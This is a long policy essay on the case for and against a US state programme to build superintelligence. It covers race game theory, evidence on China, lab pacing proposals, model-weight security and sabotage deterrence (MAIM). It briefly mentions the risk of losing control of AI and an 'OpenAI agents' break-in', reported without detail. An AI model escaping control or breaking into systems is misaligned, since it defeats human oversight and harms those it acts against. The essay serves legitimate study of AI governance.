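Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are therefore the two stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

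If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing beats holding back by 5 to 4 when the rival holds back and by 2 to 1 when the rival races. A government would then race whatever it expected its rival to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman's own scores are more extreme: a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table fits their argument only if the second player's score comes first in each cell.) With those numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will too exceeds one in nine. They conclude that even rough checks on compliance would be enough.

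That conclusion depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. The required chance is

(*B* − *A*) / ((*B* − *A*) + (*J* − *R*)),

where *J* is the score for joint restraint, *R* for racing alone, *B* for both racing and *A* for holding back alone. In the first table this comes to 1/(1 + 1). A government that thought holding back alone would lead to conquest might give it a score of −8. The required chance would then be 10/(10 + 1), or 91 per cent, even though the government still liked joint restraint best.

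### Which scores each side assumes

Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be good for most of the world, so for him the best outcome is for America to race alone. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" when asked about a Chinese lead. People with these views are, by their own account, in a prisoner's dilemma.

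The second argument is that China will race regardless. Someone who believes this should race even with the scores in the first table, because *p* is then close to zero. Michael Kuiken's advice to assume that China might surprise the United States at any time is a version of this argument. Evidence about China can weaken it, but not the first argument, which is about what superintelligence would do for its owner.

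Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments mainly want to survive. A government that wants domination for its own sake may accept the dangers and rank winning alone as the best outcome. Enmity can also affect how governments rank the outcomes. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the wartime reactor work in Chicago, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who think this way might accept a more than ten per cent chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

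James Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence leads to a third set of scores. If a rival's victory would not let it conquer anyone, a state that held back alone would save a great deal of money and lose much less. Suppose holding back alone scores 2.5, more than the 2 for joining the race. Holding back then beats racing by 4 to 3 if the rival also holds back and by 2.5 to 2 if the rival races, so no treaty is necessary.

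Axios described the American labs' position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which slowing down together would be safer but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a trust dilemma equally well. The labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma only if each wanted to keep racing after all the others had stopped. The more than 1,200 employees who asked for a joint slowdown in July implied that they would rather stop if everyone else did.

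### What verification would change

In a trust dilemma, inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. They do not need to change anyone's scores. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if the United States builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building looks safer. But if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent, waiting becomes safer.

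Inspections can help in a prisoner's dilemma too. Suppose they detect a cheating state with probability *q*, early enough for the other to resume work and catch up. Cheating is then worth 5 if undetected and 2 if detected, an average of 5 − 3*q*. Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds one third. This fails if detection comes too late, and a cheating state that had begun an intelligence explosion might gain an insurmountable lead within weeks.

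Arms control agreements are rare even though arms races are expensive. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can tell the banned activity from civilian work, and when the technology isn't spread throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and states could keep separate from their military computers. They also suggest using whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips to help check compliance.

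This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. The most likely route to superintelligence runs through commercial products, since the models that companies sell as programming assistants also help build their successors. Amodei says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. Labs can also divide post-training, which now takes much of their compute, into smaller jobs. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that spreading training over many sites, or finding methods that need less compute, would make controls harder.

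The New Indian Express column makes a similar point using the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground, where they could not. Satellites can count missiles and can probably spot a new data centre the size of a small town, but they cannot show whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. Governments could therefore check a ban on very large new sites much more easily than a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

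The results on information in *Racing to the Precipice* also suggest that inspectors who learned which side was ahead, and by how much, might make both sides more reckless. An ideal inspection would therefore show only that a state was keeping the agreement. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that too much secrecy makes it hard to build the trust that an agreement requires.

### Leaders, laggards and pauses

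*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) combines elements of both models. Its two states can pause as well as race, and losing control of AI can be worse than losing the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster but never the lesser evil by a wide enough margin to make anyone stop. The results depend on the gap in ability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and whether the prize exists at all. Four situations can arise:

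- Safe Harmony: both sides pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will use the pause to win.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up.

Harmony and Preemption match what Armstrong and colleagues found, and the other two are new. Subversion is the most relevant to a United States that is ahead and wants to slow down. According to the New Indian Express column, Subversion ends when the trailing state becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off that state's chips does not end it. The more leaders in Washington value winning, the fewer the cases in which the model allows any agreement.

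*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion by treating the race as an investment decision. Investors facing great uncertainty usually do better to wait. But if finishing first is worth −1 and finishing second is worth −3, each side may rush to be first even though both expect racing to leave them worse off. The paper calls this the "suicide region" and predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they don't change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think checks can change expectations even if the payoffs stay the same.

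The paper uses this to explain why the United States and China are both speeding towards AGI despite the danger, but there is less to explain if China is not doing so.

### Whether China is racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who proposed the Manhattan-style programme, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report, published the same day, offered no evidence for this. It did note Beijing's ambition to lead the world in AI, which dates from a 2017 State Council plan. The plan's target was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) by 2030, which is less than American technology companies now spend on data centres in a single year. It reads like an industrial policy and contains nothing resembling a Manhattan Project. But the plan predates ChatGPT's release in 2022, so it can't show what Chinese leaders decided afterwards.

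Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China shows none of the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the fear of China.

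Other Chinese policies also suggest that Beijing is not racing. In January, it told Chinese companies to hold off buying Nvidia chips. A government that believed the winner of a race in the next few years would dominate the world would surely have taken them, and would be unlikely to let the best Chinese models be released as open-weight. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China, which suggests that it has not fully adopted a racing policy either.

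None of this rules out a secret programme. A state hiding one would say the same things in public, and its companies might go on publishing models as cover. Rendall and colleagues also cite a news report from October 2025 that Chinese officials and companies had started talking about superintelligence. So it also matters how much a hidden project could achieve. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and its largest single project probably has between a fifth and a quarter of the American total. If Beijing secretly pooled every AI chip in the country, it would still have less than a third as much compute as that project. It would also have to take the chips away from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose customers would notice. The compute gap is less reassuring than it looks, though, because Kimi K2.5 showed that a later entrant can get far with little compute.

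The most serious recent accusation came in September 2026, when three American security agencies said in an advisory that six Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up and will ignore American companies' terms of use to do it, but weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Distillation helps a company approach the model it copies, though the copier still needs new ideas and more compute to get ahead. Plenty of commercial rivals would also copy American models even if China's government had no interest in AGI.

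But copying affects the case for a state programme. If Chinese companies learn from American models soon after release, every American advance also speeds up China's progress. A secret programme that released nothing would prevent this copying, but it would also give Beijing a reason to start its own.

On the public evidence, China has several companies working hard to catch up and a government that wants an AI industry independent of the United States, but it does not appear to have a state programme to build superintelligence first. The evidence for this conclusion is fairly good, but it is mostly that certain things have not happened, so one credible intelligence report could overturn the conclusion. American officials have exaggerated a rival's progress before. In the late 1950s politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have four intercontinental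 missiles when the United States had dozens.

How China would react to an American programme is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues think that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race has begun. Limited evidence comes from September 2026, when Amodei published a proposal to slow AI development while keeping China behind. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called it an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times is more combative than China's diplomats and may not reflect the views of China's leaders. Still, a plan to win outright would be unlikely to reassure Beijing if a plan to slow down drew that response.

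### The German bomb effort

The United States has already run one crash programme against a rival that had stopped racing. German officials decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, and their physicists continued only a small research project. Fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons the Americans hurried. That fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and access to uranium.

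In November 1944, an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German bomb project was years behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left Los Alamos because he no longer saw a reason for the work. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the project had a large staff, billions of dollars in factories and a new purpose, the war against Japan. If the people running a superintelligence programme discovered that China was not racing, they could find it just as hard to stop.

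The American programme also started a race with the Soviet Union. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union set up a modest project, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima. Today Chinese researchers would likewise notice if hundreds of leading scientists at American labs suddenly stopped publishing or moved to a guarded site.

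Hindsight can make the American decision of 1942 look worse than it was. American officials knew almost nothing about the German project, and they were at war with a government that would have used a bomb. If Germany had gone ahead, they would have been right to hurry. The parallel with China is therefore weaker than critics of a race sometimes suggest, but the difference mostly weakens the case for a crash programme. The United States is at peace with China, can test Chinese models within days of release and can watch Chinese data centres by satellite, so it has far less excuse for guessing what China is doing.

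### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading American labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technical tools and rules. They said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

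The letter asks for less than much of the coverage suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it requests a means of slowing AI development that governments could use later, and does not ask anyone to slow down now. That makes it hard to oppose. It is also a sensible first step in a trust dilemma, because a state cannot make its own slowdown conditional on its rival's unless both have a way of checking. The objections Axios reports are to a later slowdown. Around 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and officials fear that if the United States slowed down alone, China would take the lead.

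### Amodei's plans

In September, after the OpenAI agents' break-in, Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes its three steps. First, each frontier lab would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and working up to a possible full pause. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, but Trump rejected a slowdown.

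On 30 November Amodei followed this with proposals for American law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes. Companies would have to:

- assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally
- submit models to independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe ones
- let outside evaluators work inside the company
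- wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- meet safety thresholds before going further

Anthropic already keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

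The waiting period addresses the race among American labs, because a law that binds all of them stops any one from gaining an advantage by skipping the wait. No company can achieve that by its own restraint. The law would not bind Chinese labs, however. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if the law holds American labs to a safety level of 0.8 and a Chinese lab chooses 0.5, the Americans finish first only if their ability is at least 0.3 higher. A single 90-day wait could use up as much as three months of a lead that Epoch AI estimates at seven months. The real loss would be smaller, because labs could keep using their older models for research and Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy.

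Amodei proposes keeping China behind by other means, including measures against distillation and tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and thinks it may be larger than Amodei says. But Amodei is asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while trying to widen the gap, and the reaction in the Global Times shows how that looks from China. Controls may give the United States more time for safety work, but they seem more likely to reduce China's willingness to sign an agreement than to increase it.

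### Objections from opposite directions

Some critics think such rules would make America lose the race. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked an earlier proposal for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted years of delay, a Chinese victory and rules that protect the largest companies from new competitors. The fear of a Chinese victory depends on whether China is racing, as discussed above. The fear that big companies will write the rules is a stronger objection, and people who want more regulation share it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom but asks why Amodei, whose company is winning, should help decide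 how fast everyone goes.

The New Indian Express column offers some evidence against the suspicion, at least in Anthropic's case, noting that the Pentagon has blacklisted the company and that governments seldom punish companies that control them. Its greater concern is the evaluators, who would enter at Anthropic's invitation and under its contract, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator.

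Other critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI says that nothing in it would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that tests cannot yet show how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make risky work look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar want their ban on superintelligence instead. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The only federal bill the company has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

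Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might overtake the United States, but that reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept one that included every relevant country, which is the most important question for a trust dilemma. If he would, the obstacle is verification, which governments can work on. If he would not, he prefers racing for reasons that no Chinese concession could remove.

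### Cooperation with China

Proposals for a joint approach range from a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI to an international agency or a single shared project. Rendall and colleagues compare the shared project with the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and expect similar obstacles. They also doubt that limits on compute could last, because better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. In that case a treaty would delay superintelligence, and its value would depend on how well governments used the extra time.

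They are more optimistic about sharing research on how to keep AI under control. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share such research. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no inspectors, and Washington could begin without waiting for Beijing. It also weakens the trade-off at the centre of *Racing to the Precipice*, because a team can adopt a ready-made precaution faster than it can invent one. However, methods for controlling an AI may also make it more useful, so a lab that shares them could help a competitor catch up.

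## How rivals might try to steal or stop the programme

A state programme would aim to win a lead, and a rival could erase much of that lead by copying the programme's best model. Training such a model costs billions of dollars, but its weights are files that anyone with free access could copy. A thief could also run the model without its developer's safeguards.

If the programme were 18 months ahead of anything China could build alone, but Chinese spies copied its newest model every six months, China would be at most six months behind, and three on average. But with about a sixteenth of America's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model. Theft would improve the quality of China's AI more than the amount of work it could do. That amount would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, when the copies do the research.

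### How well the labs guard their models

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts a lab's defences into five levels according to the attackers they could stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs and mass attacks that do not target the lab in particular.
- Level 2 stops professionals who make an opportunistic attempt.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most disloyal employees.
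- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the best state agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies even when the theft is among their top priorities, and they put a thousand or more people on it for years.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or slightly below, according to security assessments that the Financial Times described on 4 December 2026 and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was "well below" what they would need against China. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that Anthropic conceded in its own risk report in August that its defences would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

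The companies already have secrets that a foreign government would want. Two days before the Financial Times article, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some current encryption, though officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread.

Better security slows research. Rosen says it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, partly for security, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. The company also moved dozens of employees to security work. American models lead Chinese ones by seven months on average, so a six-week delay is about a fifth of that lead.

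Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five security levels, gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* why companies will not pay for this level of security by themselves. A company suffers only a small part of the harm if an enemy steals or corrupts its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind labs that do not. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that only the state can protect superintelligence from spies. But a law that imposed the same standard on every lab would remove the second problem without merging the labs.

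### The Gladstone study

The most detailed public warning about theft is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI and security. For the report, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also visited data centres with former special forces soldiers.

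They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Until the labs were secure, they wrote, "there is no lead for us to lose". They added that Beijing might learn about a lab's advances before Washington did, because American agencies may not spy on American companies. Security professionals they interviewed described a race that could end with China copying what it needs from an American lab close to superintelligence, Chinese agents quietly delaying the lab's remaining work, and Chinese companies completing the development themselves.

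The brothers do not recommend for or against a state programme, but they say it would need new data centres with security designed in from the start. Many components in today's centres come from China, and moving that production to America would take years. China could also slow repairs by delaying spare parts.

The brothers' evidence does not fully support their conclusion. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, mentions two specific incidents they learned of, a theft of intellectual property from a leading company's data centre and a failed attack that could have closed another centre for months. Most of the rest is testimony from unnamed people, and many passages are blacked out in the public version. Some of their contacts had already complained about lax security, so the sample probably over-represents people who were worried. OpenAI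 told TIME that the claims about it appeared outdated, and the study is now 20 months old.

The assessments of December 2026 confirm that the labs' defences are too weak to stop a determined state. They do not show that China has the weights, and ynet notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence of a successful theft. The six Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation have been sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This suggests that Chinese companies do not have the weights, since they would hardly need to send the requests if they did. China's intelligence services might still have copies that they do not share with industry. American agencies think Beijing probably knows about the distillation, which makes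 it hard to separate commercial imitation from state espionage.

### What the highest level would take

According to a correction in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo said an AI Manhattan Project would need level 5 security only if keeping out a state's top-priority operations was critical. The article had first reported him as saying that every such project would need it. Advocates of a crash programme believe superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, so by their own account the project would meet that condition.

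No existing data centre can make full use of a frontier model and also protect it at level 5. Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. He wants the government to begin with small pilot centres that run trained models, then build full-size ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* followed in August with a design for centres that run trained models. A crash programme would also have to protect training, which involves more people and more experiments than running a trained model.

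Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, notes that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. A two-to-three-year effort that started in January 2027 would finish in 2029 or early 2030. If superintelligence became possible before then, the programme would have to build it in data centres that China could probably break into.

Staff are harder to secure than buildings. By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Even an ordinary government background check can take months or years. A programme that turned away all Chinese researchers would lose much of the talent it needed, and nationality is poor evidence of disloyalty. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who criticised the commission's proposal, doubts that top engineers would move to a remote guarded town when a start-up would hire them instead. Nevo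 replies that level 5 would not require this of everybody, because most work in a lab doesn't involve direct access to the full model's weights. Only small groups would live with the strictest rules.

In a later study, RAND found that the insights behind a model are harder to protect than its weights, because many people know them and many documents describe them, though RAND thinks labs could greatly reduce the risk. A researcher who remembers how a training method works can explain it to a rival without copying any file.

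The Manhattan Project shows that a defender may not know its secrets are being stolen. Its counterintelligence agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and in 1944 the project's internal history claimed that they had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found this claim on a page that officials had left out of the public release. In fact, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. The absence of known thefts from AI labs is therefore only mildly reassuring.

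Stolen model weights would be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to spend years building reactors and factories after it stole the American design, whereas China already has data centres that could run an American model. But a model is out of date within months, while a bomb design stays useful for decades, so a rival would have to keep stealing new models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

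Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage a state's solo bid for superintelligence as well as steal from it. In March 2025 they proposed that the threat of sabotage will deter any state from making such a bid, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack.

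Like advocates of a programme, they expect superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. On their reasoning, governments facing a rival with that advantage would rather wreck the project than let it finish.

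*Superintelligence Strategy* identifies the clearest trigger for rivals to intervene as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. This could quickly produce an overwhelming lead. It is also when people would be most likely to lose control, so even allies might object.

Rivals would first spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it. If that failed, they would launch open cyberattacks on it and, as a last resort, strike its data centres. Each step would also serve as a warning that a worse one might follow.

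Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already largely exists, whether or not governments have adopted it as a policy. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology anyway. The labs' security is poor, the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and the supply chains for chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that labs in a race would rather spend on their models.

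They therefore oppose a Manhattan-style project, because it assumes that rivals would do nothing while one country sought permanent superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja even argue that others could consider such a bid an act of war. Secrecy would make matters worse, as would putting the project in a few easily attacked places.

MAIM's supporters want governments to make the threat more predictable. States would tell each other which activities would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection. They would avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja hope these arrangements could eventually become enforceable agreements, since a state is more likely to accept inspections if it knows that others could stop a state that cheated.

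### Where the threshold lies

Critics doubt that anyone could say at what point sabotage was warranted. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI improving itself might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat.

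The comparison fits badly because a blackout across the United States would be a single event that everybody noticed, while the automation of research happens gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" by the end of 2026 on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Neither is fully autonomous research, but a Chinese analyst would struggle to name the month in which that began. Private labs might also reach the threshold without a state programme, so Washington could trigger sabotage by failing to regulate them.

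### Seeing the other side's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, starts from the difficulty of knowing what a rival has. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both the critique and his reply.) In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's risk report revealed a model stronger than its public ones, which the company had trained as an experiment and did not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders knew about the model only because Anthropic told them, and a government programme would disclose less.

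Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM, which at least encourages states to open their data centres to each other. If the Harris brothers are right, American labs' security is so poor that Chinese spies can see much of their work, which also helps answer the worry about visibility.

This makes it hard to have both security and deterrence. Spying and covert sabotage are the mildest ways to hold back a rival, and level 5 security would aim to prevent both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, concludes that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would rest on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise makes stability depend on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. If the American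 government followed Nevo's advice, it would remove the conditions that Hendrycks relies on.

Spreading the work over many sites, some in allied countries, would have a similar effect. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat deliberate hardening as evidence of hostile intentions that justifies a firmer response. But companies also build in many places because they need land, electricity and nearby customers. China could mistake ordinary commercial growth for preparation, or miss real preparation because it looked like growth.

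### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a simpler objection: if sabotage costs a state only its AI project, giving the project up costs it about the same. It may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, a sabotaged attempt costs it 10, and rivals stop the attempt with probability *q*. Trying is worthwhile whenever

100 × (1 − *q*) > 10 × *q*,

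which is true unless *q* is above 91 per cent. If a failed attempt cost 50, because sanctions or military retaliation came with it, a *q* of 67 per cent would be enough. The threat therefore needs either near-certain sabotage or a punishment that goes beyond AI, and a harsher punishment brings more risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Early, limited disruption would slow the state down and push it towards less dangerous methods. If it carried on, everyone else would know its intentions. They also reject attempts to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make one such attempt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where they doubt that states could reliably identify who had sabotaged them and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend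 on retaliation, because the sabotage itself stops the project, whoever did it.

History offers few encouraging examples of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. The Allies' best-known raids on German atomic research came in 1943 and 1944, after Germany had decided against a crash effort. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, and five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. The programme was not the only cause of that war, but the case is poor evidence that sabotage stays limited. None of the three countries could have retaliated with an arsenal like China's or Russia's, so their cases are weak evidence of how an attack on a great power's project would end.

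### Three ways to race without risking war

Katzke and Futerman argue that if governments share the advocates' view of superintelligence, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival. If the rival could steal the results, it would keep pace and the United States would gain little from the project. Otherwise, it might attack. They conclude that the United States could race without a serious risk of great-power war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could win.

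China's leaders may well not think superintelligence is close or decisive, as their policies on chips and open-weight models suggest. This is probably the main reason a data centre war seems remote at the end of 2026. But this could easily change, because a crash programme worth hundreds of billions of dollars would show Beijing how seriously Washington took the idea. Katzke and Futerman add that if China has not recognised the importance of superintelligence, the United States has no race to win. That goes slightly too far, since a government might want to build a lead in case China did so later, though building one would risk provoking the reaction it feared.

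Secrecy looks harder now than it did in December 2024. Labs below security level 3 cannot hide their work from Chinese intelligence, Congress could hardly approve such spending unnoticed, and satellites would probably spot the data centres. The abilities of an unreleased model are easier to hide, at least from the public. Rivals might therefore see an enormous American programme without knowing its results. This is close to the worst combination, because they would have to guess how long they had left.

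Evidence on whether China thinks it can win is mixed. Chinese models are only months behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed officials in Washington when it came out in July 2026. That same month, someone leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made to investors. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years. "This problem is currently basically unsolvable," he said, according to Transformer. Liang does not speak for Beijing, but the government must know the same figures. Pooling American chips into a single project would make a Chinese victory look even less likely, which would weaken this safeguard. The safeguard would hold only if the race stayed close, but then the United States would lack the spare time that is supposed to make its programme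 safe.

Rivals might also see no need to steal or stop the American programme if they agree with James Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, or if they expect the programme to fail. Katzke and Futerman set both possibilities aside. Anyone who relies on either has to accept that rivals would consider the programme much less important than its backers do.

### Whether preparing for war could cause one

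States have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to become too strong. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to one. Officials with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not end a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over computers that appear to be harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles close to its coast.

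A simple calculation shows how a government could move from one view to the other. Let *p* be the chance, in a rival's eyes, that the programme will end in American domination, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If the rival considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, attacking looks better when

*s* × *p* > *w*.

With *s* at 50 per cent and *w* at 10 per cent, the rival would attack once *p* passed 20 per cent. If it thought nuclear war twice as bad as domination, it would wait until *p* passed 40 per cent. Early in a programme *p* might be only 2 or 3 per cent, so the rival would not attack. But *p* would rise with every success, so the danger of an attack would be greatest shortly before the programme reached its goal.

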